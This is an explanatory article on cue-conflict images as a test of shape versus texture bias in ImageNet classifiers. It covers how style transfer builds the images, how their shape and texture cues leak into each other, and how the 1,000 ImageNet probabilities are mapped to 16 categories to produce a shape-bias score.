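# Cue-conflict images as a measure of shape versus texture bias in image classifiers

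## Shape, texture and why researchers put them in conflict

A cue-conflict image shows the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Researchers use such images to test whether a person or computer program relies on shape or texture to name what is in a picture. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018, usually cited as 2019, when it appeared at a conference), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on three pictures. For a close-up of elephant skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 81.4%. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, it was "tabby cat", at 71.1%. For the cat with elephant skin, it was again "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. The runners-up were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan, the same as for the skin alone. These three classes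 made up 99.9% of the total, leaving at most about 0.1% for all the cat classes together.

In 2019 tests on a large set of cue-conflict images, when people's answers matched either cue, they nearly always matched the shape, while the labels from four standard networks matched the texture more often than the shape. This went against a common belief about how the networks work.

### Image classifiers

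An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs one number for each class it has learned. The numbers are never negative and sum to one, so people usually read them as class probabilities and take the class with the largest number as the answer. These probabilities are relative, so a classifier with no class for "cat in elephant skin" still divides the full 100% among the classes it has.

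Most of the classifiers in this debate are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the design. A CNN is a stack of layers, each of which slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer below, sets negative responses to zero and often keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. A filter in the first layer covers a few pixels. A unit in a higher layer combines the outputs of many filters below it, so it responds to a larger region of the image, called its receptive field. The last layer produces class probabilities. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the filters slightly to raise the probability of the correct class. This procedure does not favour one property of the object over another, so the network can learn to use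 anything in the image that predicts the label.

The labels here come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The version that Zeiler and Fergus used has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, such as individual breeds of dog. Because similar classes are hard to tell apart, researchers often report top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the five that the classifier rates most probable.

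### What counts as shape and what counts as texture

A cue is a property of the pictured object, such as its colour or size, that can indicate its class. Geirhos and colleagues define the silhouette as the object's outer contour. They define shape more broadly, as all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline, such as the edge of a foreleg against the chest.

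Shape can be global or local. Global shape is an object's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the shape visible within a small region, such as a corner, a curve or a single part. Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, point out that the contours of the ears may be enough to recognise a cat. Cutting up a picture of a cat and rearranging the pieces would destroy the cat's global shape but leave its ears intact.

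In the 2019 study, a texture is an image region with spatially stationary statistics. Roughly, a small window moved across the region would show much the same mix of colours, edges and spots everywhere. Fur and elephant skin qualify. A single bottle does not, because a window over the neck shows something quite different from a window over the label or the table. But a hundred bottles photographed side by side are a texture if the window is wide enough to hold a few of them, because every position then looks much like every other.

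Classes such as bottle and clock have no characteristic surface of their own, so Geirhos and colleagues used images filled with many bottles or clocks as their textures. This definition of texture is coherent, but a "bottle texture" contains dozens of complete little bottles, and a network that answers "bottle" may be responding to their contours. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their textures can contain local shapes at a very small scale. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) instead defines texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and shape as both the outline and the parts. Some of the later disagreement about what CNNs use is about whether the little bottles count as shape or texture.

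### The case for shape

Before 2019, the usual explanation of how CNNs recognize objects was what Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car.

Pictures of the networks' inner features supported this less strongly than they seemed to. Zeiler and Fergus traced strong responses inside a trained CNN back to the pixels that had caused them. They found that the second layer responded to corners and junctions of edge and colour, the third to repeated patterns such as mesh, and the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses. But the third layer's patterns are largely textures, and one feature in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind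 the objects. A feature that responds to dog faces could also be responding to eyes, nose and fur in any arrangement.

Behavioural tests addressed the question more directly. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) showed three CNNs drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in greyscale and as silhouettes. The networks named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for greyscale and a further 30 for silhouettes, but was still far above chance. People also did considerably worse on silhouettes than on the other two versions, though not as badly as the networks. In a second experiment with nine invented shapes, the networks' outputs grouped the shapes by features such as spikiness or smoothness, as people do, rather than by pixel overlap. These results show some sensitivity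 to shape, but they do not separate global from local shape, since a cat's silhouette still includes local features such as the ears.

A third line of evidence came from child psychology. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones described what psychologists now call the shape bias. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) summarise the standard procedure in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. The experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and gives it a made-up name, such as "dax". The child then sees other objects, each matching the first in only one respect (shape, size, colour or texture), and chooses which of them are also daxes. From about the age of two, children tend to pick the object with the same shape.

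Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this procedure to Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They gave it a probe image and two candidates, and recorded which candidate the network represented as more similar to the probe. In one trial the probe was a silver tuning fork, and the candidates were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The network chose the shape match in 68% of cases on photographs from the psychologists' own experiments and in 97% on a set of 30 triples that Ritter's team had collected from the web. Networks with the same design but different random starting settings varied a good deal. The alternative to shape was always colour, and a network that prefers shape to colour can still prefer texture to shape, so these results don't show whether Inception prefers shape to texture.

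### The case for texture

The evidence for texture was more scattered. Geirhos and colleagues brought it together as the "texture hypothesis", the idea that textures matter more than global shapes when CNNs recognize objects. Their wording leaves it unclear where local shape fits. Burgert and colleagues have since argued that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

Part of this evidence came from scrambled images. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a texture by a table of feature correlations. For every pair of filters in a layer, they multiplied the two responses at each position and added up the products over the whole image. The table records which features occur together but not where. An image rebuilt from such tables keeps small pieces of the original intact but loses their overall arrangement. A linear classifier given only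 the table from a network's last pooling layer still reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. Units that high in the network respond to large regions, so "texture" here may well include sizeable parts of objects.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) then tested VGG-16, a CNN, on the scrambled images. It classified 90.1% of clean images correctly and 79.4% of the scrambled ones, many of which people find very hard to recognize. But the scrambling method does not work for newer designs such as ResNet, so the result may not carry over to them.

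The same paper introduced the BagNets, which are the strongest evidence that classifying ImageNet images does not require global shape. Brendel and Bethge made them by replacing most of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, so that each unit responds only to a small square patch of the image. The network scores each patch separately for each of the 1,000 classes, averages the scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average. The positions of the patches don't affect the result. In such a model, an image of five loose wheels would get a higher score for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

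Such a model ought to do badly if recognition depended on how parts fit together. Geirhos and colleagues report these accuracies for BagNets trained and tested on ImageNet:

| Network | Patch size in pixels | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | no limit | 100% | 92.9% |

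Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher figures for the two larger patch sizes, 80.5% and 87.6%. The first equals the accuracy of AlexNet, whose success in 2012 made CNNs popular.

BagNets' use of small patches is only partly recognition by texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked up the patches that had contributed most, they found flamingo beaks, typewriter keys and the place where a groom's suit meets his neck. The network recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding up their catch. The BagNet results show that small patches suffice for ImageNet, but they leave open how much of the information in those patches is texture, because fingers and beaks are local shapes. They also don't show what an unrestricted CNN does with the rest of the image. Brendel and Bethge found that in VGG-16, parts of the image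 more than about 30 pixels apart hardly influenced each other's effect on the answer, whereas in deeper networks they interacted more.

Finally, CNNs did poorly on drawings. Ballester and Araujo (2016), in *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, gave AlexNet and GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet, 80 hand-drawn sketches from each of nine categories. AlexNet's ten most probable classes included "safety pin" for 79 of the 80 airplanes, and GoogLeNet's included "hook, claw" for all 80. The two networks gave much the same answers for cats, trucks and horses. On average, AlexNet ranked the correct class for a horse around 724th out of 1,000.

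### One cue at a time

Geirhos and colleagues began by removing shape or texture from images to test which of the two a network uses. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. From each photograph they made a greyscale version, a solid black silhouette, and a drawing of the edges found by a standard edge-detection program. A separate set of 48 images showed only textures. Human volunteers and four CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) sorted all of these images into the 16 categories.

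Both people and networks recognised nearly all of the original photographs and nearly all of the textures. For the networks, this was guaranteed because the experiment used only photographs and textures that all four networks classified correctly. This selection was sensible because if a network cannot recognise elephant skin by itself, we learn nothing about its bias when it fails to answer "elephant" to a cat in elephant skin. The selection did not guarantee high accuracy on greyscale images, but accuracy stayed as high as before, so neither people nor networks needed colour to recognise these objects. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings.

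Poor performance on silhouettes does not show that CNNs cannot use shape, and the researchers who reported it did not conclude that it does. A CNN tends to do badly on any image that differs strongly from its training images, a problem known as domain shift. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. A black cut-out on white has no shading, surface detail or background, and the absence of any of these could cause a network to fail. Jarvers and Neumann point out that a network might use both local and global shape to classify photographs, even if only some of its learned features still work on silhouettes.

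In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on 40 outline drawings that people named easily. Neither network ranked the correct class first for any of them. Yet both classified some silhouettes correctly, and an outline contains at least as much information about shape as a silhouette does, so a lack of shape information cannot explain the failures. The wrong answers offer a clue to the cause. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" among its top five classes for 19 of the 40 outlines, and the researchers suggest this is probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark marks on white. AlexNet's "safety pin" answers look like the same kind of error, in which a thin line is classified as a thin object. Training also matters, since CNNs trained on sketches classify sketches well.

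Success on silhouettes is almost as hard to interpret as failure. It shows that a network can extract some information from a contour when no other cues are available. The two hypotheses disagree about whether the network uses the contour when fur, colour and background are also available, which silhouettes don't test.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with cue-conflict images, which keep both cues but make them point to different classes. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the textures of another, hoping the result would have the statistics of a natural image rather than a diagram. If a network labels a cat with an elephant's texture "elephant", its answer followed texture over shape. The network may still have registered the cat's shape but based its answer on another property, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem.

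## How the images are made and how cleanly style transfer separates the cues

Geirhos and colleagues made their cue-conflict images with an algorithm designed to make art. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Gatys, Ecker and Bethge used it to redraw a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the styles of Turner, Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. They had published a first version as *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015).

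The style transfer algorithm takes two pictures and searches for a third that shows the objects of one, the content image, with the surface appearance of the other, the style image. For the cat with elephant skin, the content image was a photograph of a cat and the style image a close-up of elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues treated content as shape and style as texture. Whether that is fair depends on what the algorithm copies from each picture.

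### How the algorithm works

The algorithm measures every picture with VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet to recognise objects. It ignores the network's class probabilities and never changes the filters. It uses only the responses of the filters inside the network. A layer $l$ has $N_l$ filters, and each filter gives one response at each of $M_l$ positions in the picture. Let $F^l_{ij}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $j$ to the picture under construction, and $P^l_{ij}$ the corresponding response to the content image. The content loss adds up the squared differences between them:

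$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F^l_{ij}-P^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

This loss is zero only if every filter responds equally to both pictures at every position. If the cat's ear moves to the left, the responses to it move too, and the loss rises. Gatys and colleagues computed the loss on one layer, conv4_2, the tenth of the network's 16 convolutional layers. The layer determines how much of the photograph remains. When they used a much lower layer, conv2_2, most of the fine detail survived, and the painting's texture looked blended over the photograph. With conv4_2, the objects stayed in place, but their fine edges and colours changed to match the painting.

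So "content" means whatever the filters of one middle layer respond to, and where they respond to it. That includes contours, but it may also include traces of the cat's own fur.

For style, the algorithm needs a way to compare surfaces without comparing positions. It uses the table of feature correlations that Gatys and colleagues had introduced for textures in 2015, which mathematicians call a Gram matrix:

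$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}$$

The sum runs over all positions $k$ in the picture. If $A^l$ is the Gram matrix of the style image, the mismatch in one layer is $E_l$, and the style loss is a weighted sum of the mismatches:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2 \qquad L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l w_l E_l$$

The fraction in front corrects for the size of the layer. Gatys and colleagues used five layers with equal weights, from conv1_1, the first convolutional layer, to conv5_1, the thirteenth. The algorithm then looks for the picture with the lowest total loss:

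$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$$

The search usually begins with random noise. The algorithm runs the noise through VGG-19, computes both losses and works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each pixel would affect the total loss. This is the same calculation used to train a network, but applied to the pixels instead of the filters. A standard optimisation routine, L-BFGS, then adjusts all the pixels together, and the cycle repeats. Generating a picture of about 512 × 512 pixels took up to an hour on a graphics processor of the time.

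Usually no image can fully match both the content of the photograph and the style of the painting, so the result is a compromise, and the ratio α/β determines the balance. At a ratio of 1/10,000, Gatys and colleagues got a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph in it. At 1/10, the photograph was easy to make out, but the style matched the painting poorly. Most of their examples use ratios between these two.

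### A Gram matrix by hand

Suppose a layer has only two filters and four positions. One filter responds to dark stripes and the other to orange:

| Filter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The entry for stripes with stripes is 2² + 0² + 1² + 3² = 14. Orange with orange gives 1² + 0² + 2² + 1² = 6. Stripes with orange gives 2·1 + 0·0 + 1·2 + 3·1 = 7. The Gram matrix is therefore

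$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 7 \\ 7 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Shuffling the positions so that old position 3 comes first, followed by 1, 4 and 2, changes the stripe responses to 1, 2, 3, 0 and the orange responses to 2, 1, 1, 0. The sums are then 1 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 14 for stripes with stripes, 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 for orange with orange, and 2 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 7 for stripes with orange. Shuffling cannot change the matrix, because it only reorders the terms in each sum, so the style loss between the two arrangements is zero. A content loss computed on the same responses would be 11.

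But the matrix does change if the two filters' responses move independently. Suppose the stripe responses stay where they were and only the orange responses are rearranged, to 0, 2, 1, 1. The entries 14 and 6 stay the same, but the entry for stripes with orange falls from 7 to 2·0 + 0·2 + 1·1 + 3·1 = 4. Two of the four entries are now off by 3, so the mismatch is (9 + 9)/256, or about 0.07. So the Gram matrix reflects whether stripes and orange occur together, as they do on a tiger, but not where in the picture they occur.

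### Why small shapes survive

Style transfer does not cleanly separate texture from shape, because a Gram matrix keeps some information about local arrangement. Each filter response covers a patch of the picture, so it can depend on the shape within that patch. For example, a filter that responds to a bottle neck gives a high response wherever there is one. Shuffling the responses moves the bottle neck elsewhere but leaves it intact.

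The size of the patches follows from the design of VGG-19, in which every filter covers 3 × 3 positions of the layer below and each pooling step halves the width and height of the feature maps. For the five style layers, the largest region that can affect a single response is:

| Style layer | Filters | Patch in pixels | Share of a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 64 | 3 × 3 | 0.02% |
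| conv2_1 | 128 | 10 × 10 | 0.2% |
| conv3_1 | 256 | 24 × 24 | 1.1% |
| conv4_1 | 512 | 68 × 68 | 9.2% |
| conv5_1 | 512 | 156 × 156 | 48.5% |

These are upper limits, since a response usually depends more on the middle of its patch than on the edge. Even so, the patches of conv4_1 are twice as wide as those of BagNet-33, in which Brendel and Bethge found beaks, fingers and typewriter keys. The patches also overlap. In conv5_1, neighbouring patches are 16 pixels apart and share 140 of their 156 pixels of width, so the algorithm cannot rearrange them freely, because they have to match where they overlap.

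Gatys and colleagues showed the effect in 2015 by adding layers one at a time. When they matched only the lowest layer, the result was little more than coloured noise. When they matched all the layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the results for natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When they did the same with an ordinary photograph, larger pieces stayed intact with each added layer.

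They also noticed that the synthetic textures keep some information about position. One source picture had a small yellow box near its lower left corner, and the box appeared in about the same place in the textures. This happened because some feature maps, from conv3_1 upwards, respond strongly only along the borders of the picture. The Gram matrix discards the order of the positions but keeps any information about position that a filter has already encoded. This effect is minor compared with the survival of small shapes, which is part of how the method works. The textures would look wrong without the higher layers, but including those layers also introduces pieces of objects.

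### The original cue-conflict set

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories, five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant) and eleven man-made objects (knife, bottle, chair, clock, oven, keyboard, bicycle, car, truck, boat and airplane). They searched Google Images for the category name plus "white background" for object pictures, or "texture" for texture pictures. When that didn't find enough, they took photographs from ImageNet and painted the background white by hand, because a plain background gives better style transfer. They replaced any picture that one of their four CNNs misclassified. They ended up with ten object pictures and three texture pictures per category, or 160 and 48 in total.

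The 160 object pictures and 48 texture pictures could have made 7,680 combinations, too many to show to one person. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of a shape category and a texture category, choosing the source pictures at random and avoiding repeats for as long as they could. This produced 1,280 images, which a volunteer could view in 47 minutes. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. They left these out of the analysis, which leaves 1,200 images with a conflict. The copy distributed with TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, still contains all 1,280, so its users have to remove the 80 images without a conflict.

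The 1,200 conflict images are less varied than a set of that size could be, because each category has only three texture pictures. Each texture appears in 25 images on average. If one of the three clock textures is hard to recognise, about a third of the images with a clock texture are affected.

The check with four CNNs also guarantees less for the objects than for the textures. A network that recognises a close-up of elephant skin can use the texture, but a network that recognises a photograph of a cat on white may be relying on the fur rather than the shape. Style transfer replaces the fur with elephant skin, so if the network relied on the fur, the finished image contains a texture that it can use and a shape that it perhaps never could. An answer of "elephant" would then indicate texture use, but not a choice between two cues that the network could recognise equally well.

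Geirhos and colleagues checked the source images before style transfer but did not screen the finished images. In a footnote, they say that a substantial fraction of these seemed hard for both people and CNNs to recognise.

### What comes along with the texture

For the textures of man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures crowded with objects of the same kind. One clock texture is cropped from a photograph of clocks for sale in a Hong Kong shop, and one bottle texture is cropped from a photograph of liquor bottles. Style transfer preserves even fairly large pieces of a picture, so it can carry whole clock faces and bottle necks into the new image.

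Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat with the texture of chairs, where contours and partial silhouettes of the chairs are still visible. If a network classifies the image as "chair" because of these contours, the answer still counts as texture. The problem is much smaller for the five animal categories, where the texture is fur, feathers or skin. Comparing results for animal and man-made textures would therefore be a simple way to check how much small objects in the texture drive the result.

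Style transfer also carries over colour. The lowest style layer covers patches of 3 × 3 pixels, and some of its filters respond to particular colours, so matching its Gram matrix largely fixes the mix of colours in the new picture. When Gatys and colleagues applied the style of a photograph of New York at night to one of London by day, London took on the colours and lighting of New York. *Neural Artistic Style and Color Transfer Using Deep Learning* (2025) also describes an output that takes on the colours of the style image. A ginger cat given an elephant's texture in a cue-conflict image therefore takes on the elephant's grey as well as its wrinkles.

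Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks recognised greyscale photographs as well as colour ones. This makes it unlikely that colour explains most of the texture answers, but it doesn't rule colour out. A network can recognise a cat in a greyscale photograph because shape and texture both indicate "cat". In a cue-conflict image, shape and texture indicate different categories, so even a weak colour cue could decide the answer, and the colour always matches the texture. Converting the finished images to greyscale would remove most of the doubt.

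### Images made with a relative of the networks under test

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, raise another difficulty. Style transfer relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained CNN, so the images are not independent of the networks tested with them. Geirhos et al. (2019) used a style transfer algorithm based on VGG-19, and one of the four networks they tested was VGG-16, a slightly shallower version of the same design, also trained on ImageNet.

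This could favour texture. The algorithm adjusts the pixels until VGG-19's Gram matrices match those of the elephant skin in five layers, the highest of which is close to the output. As described in the previous section, a linear classifier given only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer classified ImageNet images almost as well as the full network. An image that matches the elephant's Gram matrices is therefore likely to contain much of what VGG-19 needs to classify it as an elephant, and related networks may need much the same. The same can't be assumed for the cat, because the content loss applies to only one layer, which is further from the output.

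The size of this effect is uncertain. People also find the synthetic textures lifelike, so the textures are not visible only to networks. The method also does not seem to depend entirely on ImageNet. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reports successful style transfer with an untrained VGG network, using a content loss, a texture loss and an extra term that favours smooth pictures. This is a little surprising, because Gatys and colleagues had tried to synthesise textures with random filters a year earlier and failed. If untrained filters are good enough, a second set of cue-conflict images made with them would show how much the ImageNet features matter. Geirhos and colleagues instead made a control set without any network, by filling silhouettes with texture.

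### Unequal cues

A conflict between two cues is informative only if both are reasonably strong. If the shape is faint and the texture vivid, a texture answer reflects the image rather than the viewer. In style transfer, the ratio α/β adjusts this balance, but the same ratio does not produce the same balance for every pair of pictures. A coarse texture can hide the thin lines of a bicycle, while the large, solid shape of an elephant stays recognizable under almost any texture. Gatys and colleagues recommend adjusting the ratio for each pair until the result looks good. Geirhos and colleagues generated their images automatically from random pairs, and they give no value for the ratio in their description of the set. Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture spreads over the white background and so takes up more of the image than the shape.

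In March 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues audited the original set in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, partly to argue for their own replacement. They show images in which one cue has almost disappeared. A keyboard with the texture of an elephant is unrecognisable, and so is a bear with the texture of clocks. Other images have a clear shape but hardly any texture. These examples show that some of the images are bad, but not how common the bad ones are or whether they favour texture overall.

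Kim and colleagues argue that a fair test needs the two cues in equal proportion. This is reasonable but hard to do, because shape and texture have no common unit. Images in which people recognise both cues equally often may still be unbalanced for a CNN, and the difference between people and CNNs is what the test is supposed to measure. Balancing the images separately for each network would be worse, because it would remove the bias being studied. A more modest requirement, which an experiment can check, is that both cues be clearly recognisable to someone who looks for them.

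### Can people see both cues?

Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment as a web survey. Of their 88 participants, 22 judged images from the original set and 66 judged images from the replacement. For each image from the original set, participants had to name both the shape category and the texture category. Before they began, they saw three ordinary example pictures of each category.

People named the shape correctly in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. Guessing among the 16 categories would be right about 6% of the time, so people could recognize many of the textures, but they missed more than half.

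Kim and colleagues also measured how far the participants agreed with one another, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. If $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer, and $\bar{P}_e$ the share to expect by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the original set, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people used all 16 categories equally often, these values would mean that two participants gave the same shape about three times in four and the same texture about one time in three.

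The figure was even lower in an earlier control experiment, in which Geirhos and colleagues told volunteers to ignore the shape and answer with the texture. Hermann and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that volunteers picked the right texture on only 14.2% of trials. But the volunteers saw each image for a fraction of a second, had a second and a half to respond and could give only one answer, so they could easily have answered with an obvious shape instead. Kim's participants could report both shape and texture, so they did not have to suppress the shape. The difference between 14% and 42% probably has more to do with the task than with the images. The images are the likelier cause of the difference between 42% and 78%, which arose within a single task.

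The choice of categories may be part of the reason. Kim and colleagues point out that the 16 categories come from earlier work on how well people and networks recognise degraded images. They suit that work because many of the objects are large and rigid with a distinctive outline, but they are less suited to a test of texture, since the surface of a boat or a car is often plain metal. Geirhos and colleagues therefore had to use crowds of objects as textures instead, and a crowd of cars is hard to identify once style transfer has broken it up and wrapped it around a bottle.

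The survey had only 22 participants, recruited through the researchers' own laboratory and personal contacts, but a gap of 36 percentage points is too large to be explained by sampling. The gap also complicates the comparison between people and CNNs. If people often cannot identify the texture, their preference for shape on these images partly reflects which cue they can recognize. For CNNs, the suspicion is instead that the shape is unrecognizable.

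The networks' answers also suggest that many images are hard to read. Kim and colleagues tested CNNs trained on ImageNet, restricting the possible answers. The networks' answers matched the shape on 20% of the images, the texture on 30%, and neither on about half. Unlike the survey participants, a network gives only one answer per image, so the 20% doesn't measure how often it could have recognised the shape. But when its answer matches neither category, the network evidently hasn't recognised either cue well.

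### Do the cues correspond to shape and texture?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the recognisable cues are the intended ones. For each category, they measured how accurately 20 networks trained on ImageNet named the shape and the texture in the cue-conflict images. The networks included some vision transformers, which process an image by comparing its patches with one another. The researchers compared these accuracies with those on silhouettes, which stand for global shape, and on edge drawings, which stand for local shape. If style transfer separates the cues cleanly, categories whose shape is easy to recognise in the cue-conflict images should also be easy to recognise as silhouettes and as edge drawings, and accuracy on the textures should be unrelated to accuracy on either.

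Kim and colleagues compared rankings of the categories using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way, −1 if they order every pair oppositely, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The shape cue correlated mainly with the edge drawings and did not follow the silhouettes. The texture cue correlated somewhat with the shape stimuli, although it should not have. Kim and colleagues conclude that the shape in these images is mostly local and that the texture cue also contains some shape information.

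Both conclusions fit the way the algorithm works. A content loss on conv4_2 compares responses that each cover at most 84 × 84 pixels, so it preserves a large outline only piece by piece. A texture made of little bottles also contains shape. But the correlations are fairly indirect evidence. CNNs may do badly on silhouettes for reasons unrelated to shape, such as the unfamiliar black-on-white format, and this alone could hide a real connection with the shape cue. Some categories may also be easy for networks in any form, which would produce a correlation between texture and edges without any leakage. The chairs and clocks visible in individual images are better evidence of leakage than the correlations.

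### Why Geirhos and colleagues chose style transfer

Style transfer has these faults, but Geirhos and colleagues chose it over simpler methods mainly to avoid the domain shift that comes with sketches and silhouettes.

Style transfer has probably reduced the domain shift, but it has not removed it. A stylised cat has shading, colour and surface detail everywhere, which a silhouette does not, but it still differs from a photograph. Gatys and colleagues report that their algorithm leaves faint noise in the picture, which seems to resemble the filters of the network and is more noticeable when both sources are photographs. Both sources are photographs in every image of the original set. The large share of answers that match neither cue also suggests that the images still differ from what the networks were trained on.

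A second reason was that style transfer separates shape from texture more clearly. Geirhos and colleagues also tried filling silhouettes with texture, but found the results much more difficult to interpret because the images lacked a clear-cut distinction between the two. This makes sense because they define shape to include the contours inside the outline. A cat-shaped cut-out of elephant skin has no eyes, mouth or edge between foreleg and chest, whereas a stylised cat can keep all of these.

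Their definition of texture, a region with stationary statistics, answers the complaint about little bottles, at least on its own terms. A Gram matrix describes exactly such statistics, so by that definition the bottles are texture and nothing has leaked. But this definition weakens the conclusion. A network that chooses the "texture" label for such an image has classified it by many small objects rather than one large one, and it may have recognised the small objects by their shape. When the texture is elephant skin or cat fur, choosing the texture label is closer to what most people would call a texture bias.

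Gatys and colleagues cautioned from the start that content and style cannot be completely disentangled, and that it is unclear what belongs to the style of a picture. They note that nobody could paint in the style of *The Starry Night* without producing something that looks like its stars. They count a transfer as successful if the result looks like the style image but shows the objects of the content image, a standard they admit is imprecise. This standard is sensible for making art, but a psychological test needs a stricter one because it matters how much of each picture comes through.

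Neither of the two reasons concerns colour or the balance between the cues. Converting the images to greyscale would be a fairly easy way to deal with colour. The algorithm already controls the balance through the ratio α/β. By changing this ratio in small steps, an experimenter could turn one pair of pictures into a series that runs from almost pure elephant skin to an almost untouched cat, and record where each person and each network switches from "elephant" to "cat". The original set has only one image from each such series.

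## How answers become a shape-bias score

A volunteer who sees a cat with elephant skin answers by clicking one of 16 category icons. A network trained on ImageNet instead produces 1,000 probabilities, including separate ones for dozens of kinds of bird and more than a hundred dog breeds. Researchers must therefore convert the probabilities into one of the same 16 categories, compare that category with the image's shape and texture, and combine the outcomes for 1,200 images into one percentage. Each step involves a choice that can change the percentage.

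### From 1,000 probabilities to one answer

The 16 categories come from *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier study led by Geirhos. People asked to name a picture usually say "dog" rather than "German shepherd", so the researchers looked for everyday categories like "dog" that also cover many ImageNet photographs. They assigned ImageNet classes to these categories using WordNet, a dictionary database that records which things are kinds of other things. A German shepherd is a kind of dog, so its probability counts towards "dog". *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 16 categories cover 227 ImageNet classes. The scoring ignores the other 773 classes.

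An alternative is to replace the network's last layer with a 16-output layer and train it. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this because the training could change the bias. In ShuffleNet, a small CNN, the last layer holds more than half of the network's adjustable numbers.

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri and 9.6% to black swan. Indri belongs to none of the 16 categories, so it is not counted. Indian elephant counts towards "elephant" and black swan towards "bird". "Elephant" scores highest and is the texture's category, so this is a texture answer. "Cat" would have been a shape answer, and "bird" neither.

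### Adding up or averaging

The literature contains three rules for merging classes, and the choice between them makes no difference in this example but does in others. The 2017 study used the category of the most probable mapped class. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) added up the probabilities within each category, as did Hermann and colleagues. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities within each category.

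The rule that produced the original result is less clear. The methods section of the 2019 paper by Geirhos and colleagues mentions only the WordNet mapping. Tartaglini and colleagues describe the procedure as averaging, and give Indian elephant and African elephant as the two classes behind "elephant". Hermann and colleagues summed instead, and say they followed the 2019 paper.

Suppose an image has the shape of a dog and the texture of an elephant, and the "dog" category covers 100 classes. The network recognises a dog but cannot distinguish the breed, so it gives each breed a probability of 0.6%. It gives each of the two elephant classes 15%, and the remaining 10% goes to classes outside the 16 categories.

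| Merging rule | Dog | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60% | 30% | Dog (shape) |
| Average | 0.6% | 15% | Elephant (texture) |
| Most probable class | 0.6% | 15% | Elephant (texture) |

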